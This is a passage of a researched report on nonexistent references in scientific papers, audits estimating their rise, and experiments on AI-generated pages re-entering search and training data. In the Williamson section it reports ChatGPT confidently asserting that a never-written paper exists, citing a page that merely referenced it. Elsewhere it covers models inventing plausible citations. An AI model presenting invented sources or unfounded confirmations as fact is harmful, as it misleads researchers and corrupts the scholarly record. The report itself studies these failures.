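If these trends continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 nonexistent references in 2025. PubMed Central accounts for almost two-thirds of the August total despite its low rate, because it is so large. (Its count appears to be scaled up from the 10% sample.)

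### Why an excess can't identify the culprits

Suppose 10 in every 1,000 references failed to match in 2021 and 14 in every 1,000 failed in 2025. About four of the 14 are probably invented, but the matching doesn't show which four. Accusing someone of fabrication in all 14 cases would be wrong in about ten of them.

Zhao and colleagues kept this uncertainty when they compared authors. They weighted each unmatched reference by its probability of being invented, which would be 4 in 14 in this example. On arXiv, they estimate that researchers listed last on papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those listed last on comparable papers. This estimate describes a group, so it would be unfair to use it against a particular newcomer whose reference failed to match.

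The estimate also assumes that the baseline would have stayed flat without AI, but it might have risen anyway. For instance, papers from 2025 cite a lot of recent work, which databases may not have fully indexed yet. The best evidence against this explanation is that the excess was larger where authors used AI more. Across arXiv's subfields, the correlation between the excess and signs of AI writing in abstracts was 0.44, and individual papers showed a similar pattern.

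Zhao and colleagues also found that the growth came mostly from papers with only a few unmatched references. The share of arXiv papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1. They suggest that authors accept a mix of real and invented references from a model without checking them all. That is plausible, although gaps in the databases would also leave a few unmatched references in many papers.

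### The *Lancet* audit

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) examined 2.47 million papers that PubMed Central had made openly available between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. Many references in the archive carry a PubMed identifier, a number that belongs to one record in the PubMed database. The team's software fetched that record and compared it with the reference. Among the mismatches, a language model set aside references whose titles were only shortened or garbled versions of real ones. The software searched four databases for the rest, and the team classed a reference as fabricated if it was in none of them.

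Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one. That rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and found that their system was right 91% of the time, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 are not fabricated. Topaz and colleagues did not estimate how many fabricated references the system missed.

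Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the total as 4,406, with two digits swapped. If that number appears in later articles, it probably came from there.

About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an extreme case, a 2025 paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references that the team checked were made up. Each fake reference fitted the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is worrying because other authors often take their references from reviews.

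Topaz and colleagues could not establish what caused the increase. Its timing fits the spread of language models, but they also mention changes in which journals the archive includes and the growth of paper mills, which sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. In one surgical journal, two people were core authors on 11 papers published in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects such as gene-editing diagnostics and gut microbes.

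### Why the two audits differ about twentyfold

Both teams studied PubMed Central, but Zhao and colleagues found a rate of fabricated references about 20 times as high as Topaz and colleagues did. Zhao and colleagues' rate for August 2025 was 0.27%. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. They could test about 39 references in an average paper, so roughly 0.013% of the references they tested were fabricated.

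Most of the gap probably comes from the PubMed identifiers. A nonexistent paper has no identifier, so Topaz and colleagues could test a reference to one only if the reference carried a real paper's identifier. A reader's comment on the Retraction Watch article suggests that authors seldom supply these numbers. Software at the publisher or the archive probably attached them by matching each invented title to a similar real one.

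Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references that had no identifier, about 28.5 million in all, and described them as mostly websites, books and reports. Most nonexistent references would also fall into this group. A rough calculation shows that the two audits could both be right. At Zhao and colleagues' rate, 100,000 references would include 270 nonexistent ones. The 77,000 with an identifier would contain about 10, so the other 23,000 would have to contain 260, or 1.1%, which is believable for a group that includes nearly every reference PubMed could not match.

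The same reader gives an example from outside the archive, a 2025 materials science paper with at least nine references that appear to be invented. One lists "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as its authors. The reader searched other reference lists for those two names together and found more than 300 suspicious articles.

Other differences between audits come from how they define a bad reference. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) included references with real titles but substantially wrong author lists. They found at least two bad references in about one in twenty 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two leading computer science conferences. Xu and colleagues, who examined eight conferences including those two, looked only for wrong titles and checked every flagged reference by hand. They found at least one invalid reference in 1.6% of the 2025 papers.

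Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, applied a stricter test to papers on computing education. They counted a reference only if repeated manual searches found no such publication and some detail was demonstrably false. At the field's main symposium, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had one. They also found 828 references whose listed authors seemed not to match the cited paper. The most common explanation was an old problem, that the database had garbled a reference that was correct in the PDF.

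The true rate is therefore uncertain, but it is clearly rising. The increases appear in different fields and under every definition, and they remained after hand-checking.

### How 17% became 0.14%

Faulty software can also make references look fabricated when they are not. In January 2026, a preprint reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models led to no identifiable work. That November, İlter withdrew the figure in a new version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), after a reader asked how it related to the preprint's own breakdown of errors. İlter now puts the share of fabricated references at 0.14%.

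The first audit read the references from PDF files. Converting a PDF to text often removes the space after a DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication, so the software looked up the code with the next few words attached. When the lookup failed, the software counted the reference as a phantom. It also treated pieces of tables as references, and it extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers.

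İlter repeated the audit using the papers' source files. None of the 939 phantoms in the first audit was fabricated, and the new software automatically identified 652 of them as real works. The new audit found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 it could check. The first audit had missed all 13, nine of them because it had extracted nothing from the papers they were in.

Nine of the 13 references combine parts of real publications. One credits Lin, Chen and Liu with a paper on a method called ContrastiveMix. The method is real, but the paper on it is by Do, Lee and Hwang and has a different title. Two of the nine give the correct arXiv number of the paper they distort, so a program that checked only whether the number worked would approve them.

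İlter gives the new figure a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25%, but the formula treats every reference as independent, and 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers. Another 50 papers could easily give a very different result. İlter was also the only person making the final judgments, with help from an AI assistant.

Zhao and colleagues also extracted some references from PDFs, but the correction doesn't undermine their estimate in the same way. Damaged titles would have been about as common in 2021 as in 2025, so subtracting the baseline should remove most of them, whereas the first 17% figure had no baseline to subtract.

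A site that lists research papers still carries the original abstract, which gives the "17.0% Phantom Rate" as a finding. This leftover copy doesn't show that anyone has relied on the number since the correction. Zhao and colleagues did not cite it. The correction is only weeks old, so it is too early to tell which version later authors will repeat. A language model whose training data ended in mid-2026 could have learned the 17% figure but not the corrected 0.14%.

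### Past moderators, reviewers and publishers

Several people have a chance to catch a nonexistent reference before it is published. The screening rate, the share of errors they catch and correct before publication, seems to be low for these references.

Volunteer experts and automated tools screen submissions to arXiv, though not specifically for bad references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, nonexistent references made up 2.2% of all references in rejected manuscripts, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators were therefore turning away many of the worst manuscripts, but an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references still got through because moderators accept far more manuscripts than they reject.

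Invented references often survive journal publication too. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central, and 85.3% of those references were still there. If some of them were real but obscure works, editors had no reason to remove them, and the survival rate for invented references would be lower. The comparison also leaves out preprints that no journal published, including any that reviewers rejected because of their references.

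Together these results suggest that arXiv's moderators stop about 21% of nonexistent references, and that journals remove about 15% of those in the preprints they publish. In Xu and colleagues' survey of computer scientists, 23 of the 30 reviewers did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. The most influential biomedical journals had noticeably lower rates of nonexistent references than the least influential, but Zhao and colleagues found no consistent relationship between influence and rate across the wide range in between.

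Corrections after publication are rarer still. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when Topaz and colleagues did their audit in February 2026, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). That leaves about 45 papers that publishers had acted on. Many of the affected papers were only a few months old, and their publishers may not have known about the problem, so the percentage should fall if they respond to the audit.

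### Stub records

When Google Scholar can't match a reference in an online paper to a work it already has, it may create a stub record, a catalogue entry built from other papers' references without the work itself. A nonexistent paper can therefore get its own entry, with a title, usually some authors and a year, and a count of the papers that cite it. The main warning is the label "[CITATION]" in front of the title.

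Tay notes in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that stub records have a legitimate use, which is to let people find works that Google Scholar can't read, such as books that exist only in print. Tay, a librarian in Singapore, has stub records for blog posts that scholars have cited. But readers can't tell from the entry whether it refers to a print-only book or a work that nobody wrote, and a high citation count makes either look more credible. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to avoid the problem by showing only references they can match to a work in their index.

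Stub records can also spread to other systems. Some journal websites have links that help readers find a cited work through their library. Tay describes how such a link for a nonexistent paper can lead to what looks like an ordinary library record, with an option to request a copy.

Zhao and colleagues searched Google Scholar for their unmatched references and found that a growing share already appeared there as references in other papers, with no publication behind them. This share has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. A careful author who looks up a doubtful title may therefore find an entry and wrongly conclude that the paper exists.

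### A nonexistent paper with 43 citations

In December 2025 Ben Williamson, an education researcher who edits a journal, received a manuscript that cited a paper Williamson had never written. The citation named Williamson as the author of "Education governance and datafication", published in 2021 in the *European Educational Research Journal*. Williamson had published in that journal and worked on education, governance and datafication. Williamson (2026) recounts in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* that a web search turned up another version of the citation, with the same title but a different journal, the year 2022 and a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva. Williamson and Piattoeva had written together, but they had not written this paper.

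Google Scholar had a stub record for the paper, showing 43 citations. Tay found that some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that a chatbot did not introduce the error. An author could have made it, perhaps by confusing two real papers. Williamson and Piattoeva did publish on related topics in 2019 and 2020.

Tay warns that these citing papers came from very poor sources and that their dates may be wrong. The reference itself is dated 2021 or 2022, and an author writing in 2019 could hardly have cited a paper from those years. Either the 2019 paper cited an earlier variant, which Google Scholar grouped with the others, or it was written later than its stated date. The early dates therefore don't establish that the reference is older than ChatGPT, although people did make such errors before then.

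Tay then asked the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-5.2 Instant at the time, to find the paper. It confidently replied that the paper existed and cited a page from an article in another journal that had referenced it. The page was real and contained the title, but it was worthless as evidence that the paper existed.

The paid version, which spent longer on the question, sometimes identified the reference as fake because it found a social media post exposing it. Its answer changed with the wording of the question. OpenAI has since replaced both models, and newer ones may do better. But they will face the same difficulty whenever papers on the web cite a nonexistent work and no page exposes it, and nobody has written such a page for most nonexistent references.

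### Copied, or invented again

The 43 citations could have come from one invention copied 42 times, 43 separate inventions, or a mixture of copying and invention. No audit has yet measured how often each happens. In a press statement, Topaz said that other papers and systematic reviews were already citing some of the fabricated references, but did not say how many.

The misprint model can't distinguish copied references from independently invented ones, because a language model may invent the same reference more than once. *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, a paper about the Williamson reference, argues that models build such references predictably from real authors, journals, dates and keywords, according to a summary by Digital Humanities Now. A model might produce the title "Education governance and datafication" whenever someone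 asks for Williamson's work on the subject.

The two versions that Williamson found fit this explanation because they give different journals, volumes and pages, which an author copying a reference would have no reason to change. However, someone could have copied only the title and let a model invent the rest.

People can spread a nonexistent reference without AI. Harzing's *The mystery of the phantom reference* describes an article that existed only as an example of the publisher Elsevier's reference format. Nearly 400 articles in the Web of Science, a large citation index, cited it. Some of their authors may have forgotten to delete the example from a template, in which case they copied it from the publisher and not from one another.

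Xu and colleagues came closest to counting how often invalid references are copied. They found 739 invalid references in conference papers from 2020 to 2025, and the ten most repeated titles accounted for only 48 of them. One wrong title for a paper about AugMix, a method for training image classifiers, appeared in 16 papers. They traced it to a probable shared source, the "cite" button on a website hosting the real paper. In their survey, 73% of respondents got most of their references from Google Scholar's "cite" button and only 5% copied them from other papers, so a mistake in a database may spread further than one in a reference list.

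However, most of those repeated titles were garbled versions of real ones, and an author who copies a slightly wrong title can still find the paper. Nobody knows whether completely invented references spread the same way. Preprints also complicate the count, because a reference that appears in both a preprint and its journal version can be counted twice even though nobody copied it.

Researchers could distinguish copying from reinvention by asking several models for references on the same subject thousands of times, with web search turned off, and recording how often each nonexistent title came up. A title that the models almost never produce but appears in twenty papers has probably been copied. İlter suggests tracing unusual combinations of title, authors and identifier, since two separate inventions are unlikely to match on all three. The references that Zhao and colleagues accepted in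 their final step would be a good place to start, because they would include any invented title that several papers had cited.

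## Generated articles that return through search

ChatGPT confirmed the existence of a paper that Ben Williamson never wrote, using a page that cited the paper as evidence. If someone had published ChatGPT's answer, a search assistant could have found it and cited it in turn. The audits of AI Overviews checked each answer against its sources only once. To see what happens when answers become sources, researchers have repeated the cycle of generating and retrieving answers many times in closed collections of documents, where they know which pages a model wrote.

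*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) established the design of these experiments by repeatedly adding generated answers to a searchable collection. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) used a similar design with newer models and web pages.

### Filling the pool with generated pages

Yu, Kim and Kim, of the Korean search company Naver, took 1,000 queries from MS MARCO, a public set of search queries with answers that people have checked. They collected ten web pages for each query through Google. They then added one page per query in each of twenty rounds, all written by GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap OpenAI model.

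The model wrote each page from a random selection of the ten originals. Yu and colleagues instructed it to act as a specialist in search engine optimization (getting pages ranked highly) and to work in rare keywords from the originals. They chose a cheap model because they expected content farms, sites that mass-produce articles to attract visitors, to do the same.

A ranker then picked the ten best pages, and GPT-5-nano answered the query from them, with citations. Yu and colleagues tried two rankers, GPT-5-nano itself and BM25, a standard formula that scores a page by how often it contains the query's words and gives rare words more weight.

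They tracked generated pages through three stages:

- the pool rate is the share of all available pages that are generated
- the exposure rate is the generated share of the top ten results
- the citation rate is the generated share of the pages cited in the answer

For example, if ten of a query's 20 pages are generated, the pool rate is 50%. If seven of the top ten pages are generated, the exposure rate is 70%. If the answer cites five pages and four are generated, the citation rate is 80%. The actual results after ten rounds were close to these rates.

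| Generated pages added | Pool rate | Exposure rate (BM25) | Citation rate (BM25) | Answers correct (BM25) | Exposure rate (GPT-5-nano) | Answers correct (GPT-5-nano) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 33% | 43% | 56% | 69.5% | 45% | 70.2% |
| 10 | 50% | 68% | 77% | 69.1% | 76% | 70.9% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% | 87% | 67.7% | 80% | 70.2% |

In the last round, about eight of the 20 generated pages reached BM25's top ten, compared with two of the ten originals, so a generated page was about twice as likely to get there. The preference was already strong after five rounds, but it is partly obscured in the table because there were only five generated pages to fill ten places, so the exposure rate could not exceed 50%.

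BM25 probably favoured the generated pages because of their keywords. Neural rankers can favour generated text because of how they are trained, as Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. These rankers often learn from passages that people have marked as relevant to a query. Such passages tend to be more fluent than the rest, as do generated ones, so a ranker that learns to reward fluency will also reward generated text. Three rankers that had been trained without relevance labels all shifted towards generated passages when Huang and colleagues trained them on the labels in the MS MARCO dataset. Fluency can't be the whole explanation, because its correlation with the rankers' scores was very weak, at about 0.03 or less.

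### Why the answers stayed accurate

About 68–70% of answers remained correct even as generated pages came to dominate the search results, mainly because the generated pages were good. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, compared every page with the reference answer and counted 66.8% of the generated pages as correct, but only 51.7% of the originals. Many of the originals not counted as correct probably did not address the question, rather than answering it wrongly. A page that combines several originals has more chances to include the answer.

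It is more surprising that accuracy did not rise. If BM25 had ranked correct and incorrect pages equally well, the correct share of its top ten would have grown from 52% to about 64%. But the new pages added little evidence, because the model had made them from the same ten originals. A blend of the originals probably didn't contain an answer that none of them had, and when several did have the answer, the answering model already had it too. Similarly, the 220,553 supporting paths in Greenberg's citation network multiplied without new experiments.

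The search results lost independent sources. A reader who finds the same statement on eight pages may take the repetition as confirmation, even though all eight came from the same ten originals. A mistake in one original can appear on several of the eight, while an original that would expose it may no longer be in the top ten. Yu and colleagues describe this as a collapse in diversity, though they inferred it from the share of generated pages rather than measuring how similar the pages were.

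In all twenty rounds, the model wrote from the original pages, not from pages it had added earlier, so errors could not pass from one generated page to another. The experiment shows how generated pages can crowd out others, but not how errors build up afterwards.

### Deliberately false pages

In a second test, Yu and colleagues filled the pool with false pages. GPT-5-nano wrote an engaging draft without seeing the originals, then replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. The judge still counted 38.4% of these pages as correct, presumably because the changes did not affect the detail needed to answer the query.

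These pages did much worse. BM25 gave them 24% of the top ten when they made up half the pool and 19% when they made up two-thirds, while the GPT-5-nano ranker kept them below 0.1%. Even when they reached the top ten, the answering model almost never cited them, with a citation rate of at most 0.5%.

Random selection would have given the false pages 67% of the places in the last round, so BM25 was ranking them well below the originals, although Yu and colleagues call its result a critical vulnerability. BM25 only counts words, so it can't have recognized that the pages were false. More likely, they lacked the keywords that the model had copied from the originals in the first test.

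With BM25, the share of correct answers fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. This drop could be chance, because accuracy with the other ranker varied between 66.6% and 69.0% even though almost no false pages reached the top ten.

A page with an accidental summary error is more like the pages in the first test. It is a fluent article based on real sources, with the right keywords and mostly correct facts. A ranker that filters out crude fabrications may therefore let it through, but neither test measured how such pages ranked.

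### How a wrong answer becomes permanent

In the 2024 experiment, Chen and colleagues took 200 questions from each of four question sets. Five language models, all now long out of date, first answered from memory, and the researchers added the answers to a collection of human-written text. In later rounds, the models answered from whatever a search of the growing collection returned, and the researchers added those answers too, so errors could pass from one round to the next.

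After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. On two of the question sets, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results fell by about a fifth between the first round and the last. The models still answered about as many questions correctly as before.

These two results are consistent once the questions are separated by whether the models answered them correctly. Correct answers filled the search results for their questions, so nearly every result was right. When the models answered wrongly, their answers pushed out the human-written texts that contained the right answer. This made the search results worse without lowering the models' scores, because the models were already getting those questions wrong. By the end, fewer than 1% of questions changed from right to wrong or back between rounds. Average accuracy can therefore look good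 while individual errors become very hard to correct.

Newer models also settle on one answer. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Graphite, a marketing firm. They had a model answer a question ten times from the same web pages, expanded one of its answers into an article, added the article to the sources and repeated the process. When they asked GPT-5.2 for the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site, its first ten lists all differed. Five rounds later, all ten lists named the same streamers. They included one who had originally been on half the lists and left out another who had often appeared.

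Of 1,528 such simulations, 79.6% ended with ten answers that named the same things or paraphrased one another. This did not happen when Druck and Smith added no articles written by the model.

The models cited an article based on their own earlier answer 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-generated pages and 7.4% for pages by people. This was partly because these articles addressed the question directly. But among sources with top marks for directness, organization and relevance, the models still cited articles based on their own answers 38.2% of the time and other sources 13.3%. The same tendency may help explain why the citation rate exceeded the exposure rate in Yu and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-5-nano wrote both the pages and the answers.

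Druck and Smith measured the variety of answers, not their accuracy, because there is no correct list of the best streamers. Chance partly determined which names survived, much as a misprint can become common if it is copied early. A factual error in an early answer could likewise become permanent or disappear.

### The same rates on the real web

Other researchers have measured each of the three stages on the real web. For the pool, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages and corrected for errors by AI-text detectors. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% on the most prominent sites, as measured by links from other sites, and 27.5% on the least prominent.

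*DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often machine-written sites appear in search results by sending Bing 10,000 how-to queries in 2025. Of the sites in the results that could be classified, 13.6% were mostly machine-written, and 43.8% of queries had at least one such site in the top ten. Both figures are underestimates because the detector misses text from the newest models.

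Allaham and Diakopoulos found an overall citation rate of 16% for AI search engines, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. Druck and Smith found a rate of 42.7% for ChatGPT in June 2026, but they used a different detector and counted partly generated pages. Most of their questions also asked for comparisons of products, businesses and the like, which marketers often write about.

These studies cover different pages and dates, so comparing their rates can't show whether search engines amplify generated text. Bing's rankings are better evidence. Machine-written sites had a median rank of 12 and other sites 11, so Bing ranked the two about equally, whereas the rankers in the experiments favoured generated text. The experiments also left out the new pages that people keep publishing, which compete with the generated ones. Still, Aral and colleagues found that AI search gave less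 varied answers than ordinary search and linked to fewer little-known sites. Recirculation would produce these differences, but they could have other causes.

### Repeating a false claim without endorsing it

These experiments counted a page or an answer as right or wrong, but an article can also repeat a false claim without taking a position on it. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, measured this separately. One of the facts in the experiment was that NASA announced a discovery about Mars at a 2015 briefing in Washington. The false version moved the briefing to Houston. An article might handle this in four ways:

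| What the article might state | False claim present | Endorsed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "NASA held the 2015 Mars briefing in Washington." | No | No | No |
| "NASA held the 2015 Mars briefing in Houston." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Some posts put NASA's 2015 Mars briefing in Houston, but it was in Washington." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Some posts put NASA's 2015 Mars briefing in Houston, others in Washington." | Yes | No | No |

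The last article does not mislead a careful reader, but the next writer can take the whole false claim from it.

Liu used twelve facts, each paired with a version in which one detail was wrong. One false version gave the musician Carlos Santana's birth year as 1948 instead of 1947, and another said people domesticated horses around 8000 BC instead of 4000 BC. Four models wrote short articles for a general audience, two per round for each fact, over five rounds. Each article drew on twelve texts. Six gave the false version, two gave the correct one, two gave background, and Liu varied the remaining two.

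After two shared rounds, the experiment split into paired branches. The last two texts were articles from the previous round in one branch and outside texts padded to the same length in the other. Three-quarters of the outside texts gave the false version. Everything else was the same, so any systematic difference between the branches should come from reusing the articles. The experiment produced 768 articles, including 96 in each branch in the final round.

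The table compares those final articles. In each cell, the first number is for the branch with outside texts and the second is for the branch with returned articles.

| Model | Articles per branch | False claim present | False claim endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24 | 24 → 24 | 3 → 6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 24 | 22 → 22 | 7 → 3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 24 | 22 → 23 | 4 → 3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 24 | 17 → 23 | 8 → 2 |
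| All four | 96 | 85 → 92 | 22 → 14 |

Reusing articles raised the share of articles that contained the complete false claim by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 13.5). The share that endorsed the claim fell by 8.3 points, but its confidence interval runs from a fall of 22.9 to a rise of 6.3, so endorsement may not have fallen. The number of articles that contained the claim without rejecting it rose from 70 to 74, which could also be chance.

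Even the first result depends heavily on one model. Kimi accounts for six of the seven additional articles, while the combined count for the other three models rose only from 68 to 69 out of 72. Liu's confidence intervals account for variation in the choice of facts but not in the choice of models, so they make the result look more general than it is.

The gap between repeating and endorsing the false claim is much better supported. In both branches, about nine in ten articles contained the complete claim, while fewer than one in four endorsed it. All four models showed this gap. A test for endorsement alone would have missed most of the articles from which another writer could pick up the error.

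The high starting level is partly due to the study's design. False texts outnumbered correct ones by three to one, and nobody asked the models to check anything. Because 85 of 96 articles already contained the claim, there was also little room for an increase. If the outside texts were mostly accurate, the starting level would probably be lower, and reusing articles could have a larger or smaller effect.

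Returned articles might both raise presence and lower endorsement because they often reported the two versions as a dispute, and a model that reads about a dispute may describe it again. An outside text gave only one version. Liu similarly suggests that repeated writing turns assertions into reports of what others claim. In the muscle-disease papers Greenberg studied, by contrast, later authors dropped the word "may" and stated a hypothesis as fact. Five rounds with two writers may be too few to show whether models eventually do this too.

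The results also varied by fact. No final article called Bill Clinton the 43rd president (he was the 42nd) without rejecting the claim, probably because the models had already learned the correct number. But in each branch, all eight final articles about horses gave the wrong date without rejecting it. For the Mars briefing, the number of articles that mentioned Houston without rejecting it rose from six of eight to all eight, while endorsements fell from two to none. For a quotation from the German politician Heiko Maas, reuse reduced the number of unrejected errors from six to four.

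Language models also judged the articles. GLM labelled every article, including its own, and Qwen independently labelled those from the final round. Qwen's labels also showed presence rising, from 79 to 84, and endorsement falling, from 19 to 9. Liu checked samples by hand. On some facts, the two models' labels differed widely. GLM labelled all eight final articles in each branch as repeating a wrong vote count in a Wisconsin court ruling without rejecting it, while Qwen labelled only four in one branch and two in the other that way. The difference was partly over how much of a claim an article must include to count as complete. Three of the four models that wrote the articles were "Flash" models, the fast, cheap versions in their families, so stronger models might reject more of the false claims.

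### Editing the error out of earlier articles

If later writers copy the false detail from earlier articles, removing it from those articles should make it appear less often in later ones. Liu tested this with two of the models, GLM and DeepSeek, and added three facts used in developing the experiment. The edits applied only to articles that mentioned the complete false claim without endorsing or rejecting it. In one article about the Mars briefing, "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location", which has the same number of words. The edited article still mentioned Washington and the disagreement between accounts. The models then wrote new articles, some from edited articles and some from unedited ones.

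The edits made almost no difference. On the twelve main facts, 35 of 48 new articles repeated the error without rejecting it when the earlier articles were unedited, compared with 36 when they were edited. A second run gave 36 in both cases. After the edit to the Mars article, GLM still wrote that most community posts placed the briefing in Houston. It could get the city from the outside texts, most of which still named Houston.

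Editing the articles worked better for one of the three additional facts, a quotation. GLM repeated the false wording in both of its new articles when given unedited articles and in neither when given edited ones, and the second run gave the same result. With DeepSeek, editing helped in the first run but not in the second. With two articles per condition, this shows only that an edit can sometimes work.

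The test was also weakened because only 28 of the 60 earlier articles qualified for an edit that both checking models accepted. The other 32 were identical in both conditions but still counted in the results, which diluted any effect.

A new error usually exists only in the summary and its copies. When a program first leaves the hospital out of its summary of the earplug study, for example, the study itself is still correct. Correcting the summary and its copies could remove the next writer's only source for the error. In Liu's experiment, by contrast, the false version kept arriving from outside, so the result applies better to an error that has already spread widely than to a new one.

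## A nonsense phrase in training data, and models trained on model output

In Liu's experiment, the models read the false claim again in every round, and their parameters never changed. Training does change a model's parameters, so the model can keep producing an error after the page that contained it has disappeared. A well-known example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a phrase that looks technical but doesn't refer to any real method. Electron microscopes use electrons to show details too small to see with light, and the scanning electron microscope is a common type. "Vegetative" describes plants, or bacteria that are growing instead of forming spores.

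### Two origins for one phrase

The phrase probably arose twice. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s in *Bacteriological Reviews*, a journal printed in two columns. The scanning software read across the gap between the columns. In one of the papers, from 1959, the left column mentioned the "vegetative cell wall" and the right column a study done "by means of electron microscopy".

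The phrase next turned up in the English captions and abstracts of Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. The Persian words for "scanning" (*robeshi*) and "vegetative" (*royashi*) differ by a single dot, so a person or a translation program could easily confuse them. According to Retraction Watch, the publisher MDPI corrected "vegetative" to "scanning" in one paper, which supports this explanation.

By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase. A Russian chemist had flagged it in November 2022 in a paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater. Springer Nature retracted that paper in 2024 over concerns that included compromised peer review. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, found more examples, mostly with authors from Iran. He suggested that an AI model had learned the phrase from the 1959 scan and put it into generated text, which other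 papers then plagiarized.

That can't easily explain the papers from 2017 and 2019, which predate GPT-3, the first model known to produce the phrase. Later authors could have mistranslated the term themselves, copied it from an earlier paper or accepted it from a model. The phrase looks the same in all three cases, so the count of 22 papers doesn't show how much a model contributed.

Elsevier at first defended the phrase, which one of its journals had printed in a February 2024 paper about cellulose. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the editor-in-chief considered it short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". But the cellulose came from bacteria fed on date syrup, and Magazinov ridiculed the idea that this was a vegetative structure. The editor's explanation had added a new error by giving the phrase a meaning it never had. Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

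### Which models complete the phrase

Snoswell and colleagues gave language models snippets of the 1950s papers and checked whether the models continued them with the nonsense phrase or with something sensible. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which were fairly new at the time.

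The team then compared what was known about each model's training data and concluded that the phrase had most likely entered through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports that the team could reach this conclusion only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3.

This is a reasonable guess, but GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 in other ways. It was more than a hundred times as large, and larger models memorize more of their training data, so the phrase could have been in GPT-2's training data without GPT-2 memorizing it. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on other collections, including books. To settle the question, someone would have to find the phrase in the text OpenAI used. Finding it in Common Crawl, which contains millions of gigabytes, would show only that OpenAI could have used it. The developers of most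 later models keep even the list of sources secret.

The test supports only the first half of Magazinov's theory, though Freethink writes that it "seemingly" proved the theory. It is good evidence that the models had seen the phrase in training, but it doesn't show that a model suggested the phrase to an author. The prompts came from the misread papers, so a model that had memorized the scan would complete them with the phrase even if it never used the phrase anywhere else. A better test of whether models suggest the phrase would be to have them translate Persian descriptions of scanning electron microscopy, or draft a methods section, and count how often the phrase appears.

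Snoswell and colleagues suggest that the phrase may now be permanently embedded in AI systems. Nobody appears to have published the same test on newer models. The result would be hard to predict because recent training data probably includes articles that explain the mistake, and a model could learn from them that the phrase is nonsense.

### How repeated sampling loses a rare detail

The phrase came from a scanning error in human-written papers, but models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. When this happens repeatedly, the models' output can lose quality and variety, which is called model collapse.

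Suppose 100 articles describe the earplug study, and two of them mention that it took place in a hospital. A model learns this mix perfectly and writes 100 new articles, each with a 2% chance of mentioning the hospital. The next model learns only from those. On average, two of the new articles will mention the hospital, but the chance that none will is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. One series of rounds might go like this:

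| Round | Articles that mention the hospital | Chance that the next round has none |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 13% |
| 1 | 3 | 5% |
| 2 | 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 2 | 13% |
| 4 | 1 | 37% |
| 5 | 0 | 100% |

After round 5, the hospital detail can't return, because later models have no mention of it to learn from. The detail disappears within ten rounds about 70% of the time. If the rounds continue long enough, either none of the 100 articles will mention the hospital (a 98% chance) or all of them will (a 2% chance).

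Collapse removes whatever is rare, whether true or false, so it harms accuracy when the accurate version is rare. If two articles had contained an error and the other 98 had been correct, the error would probably have disappeared.

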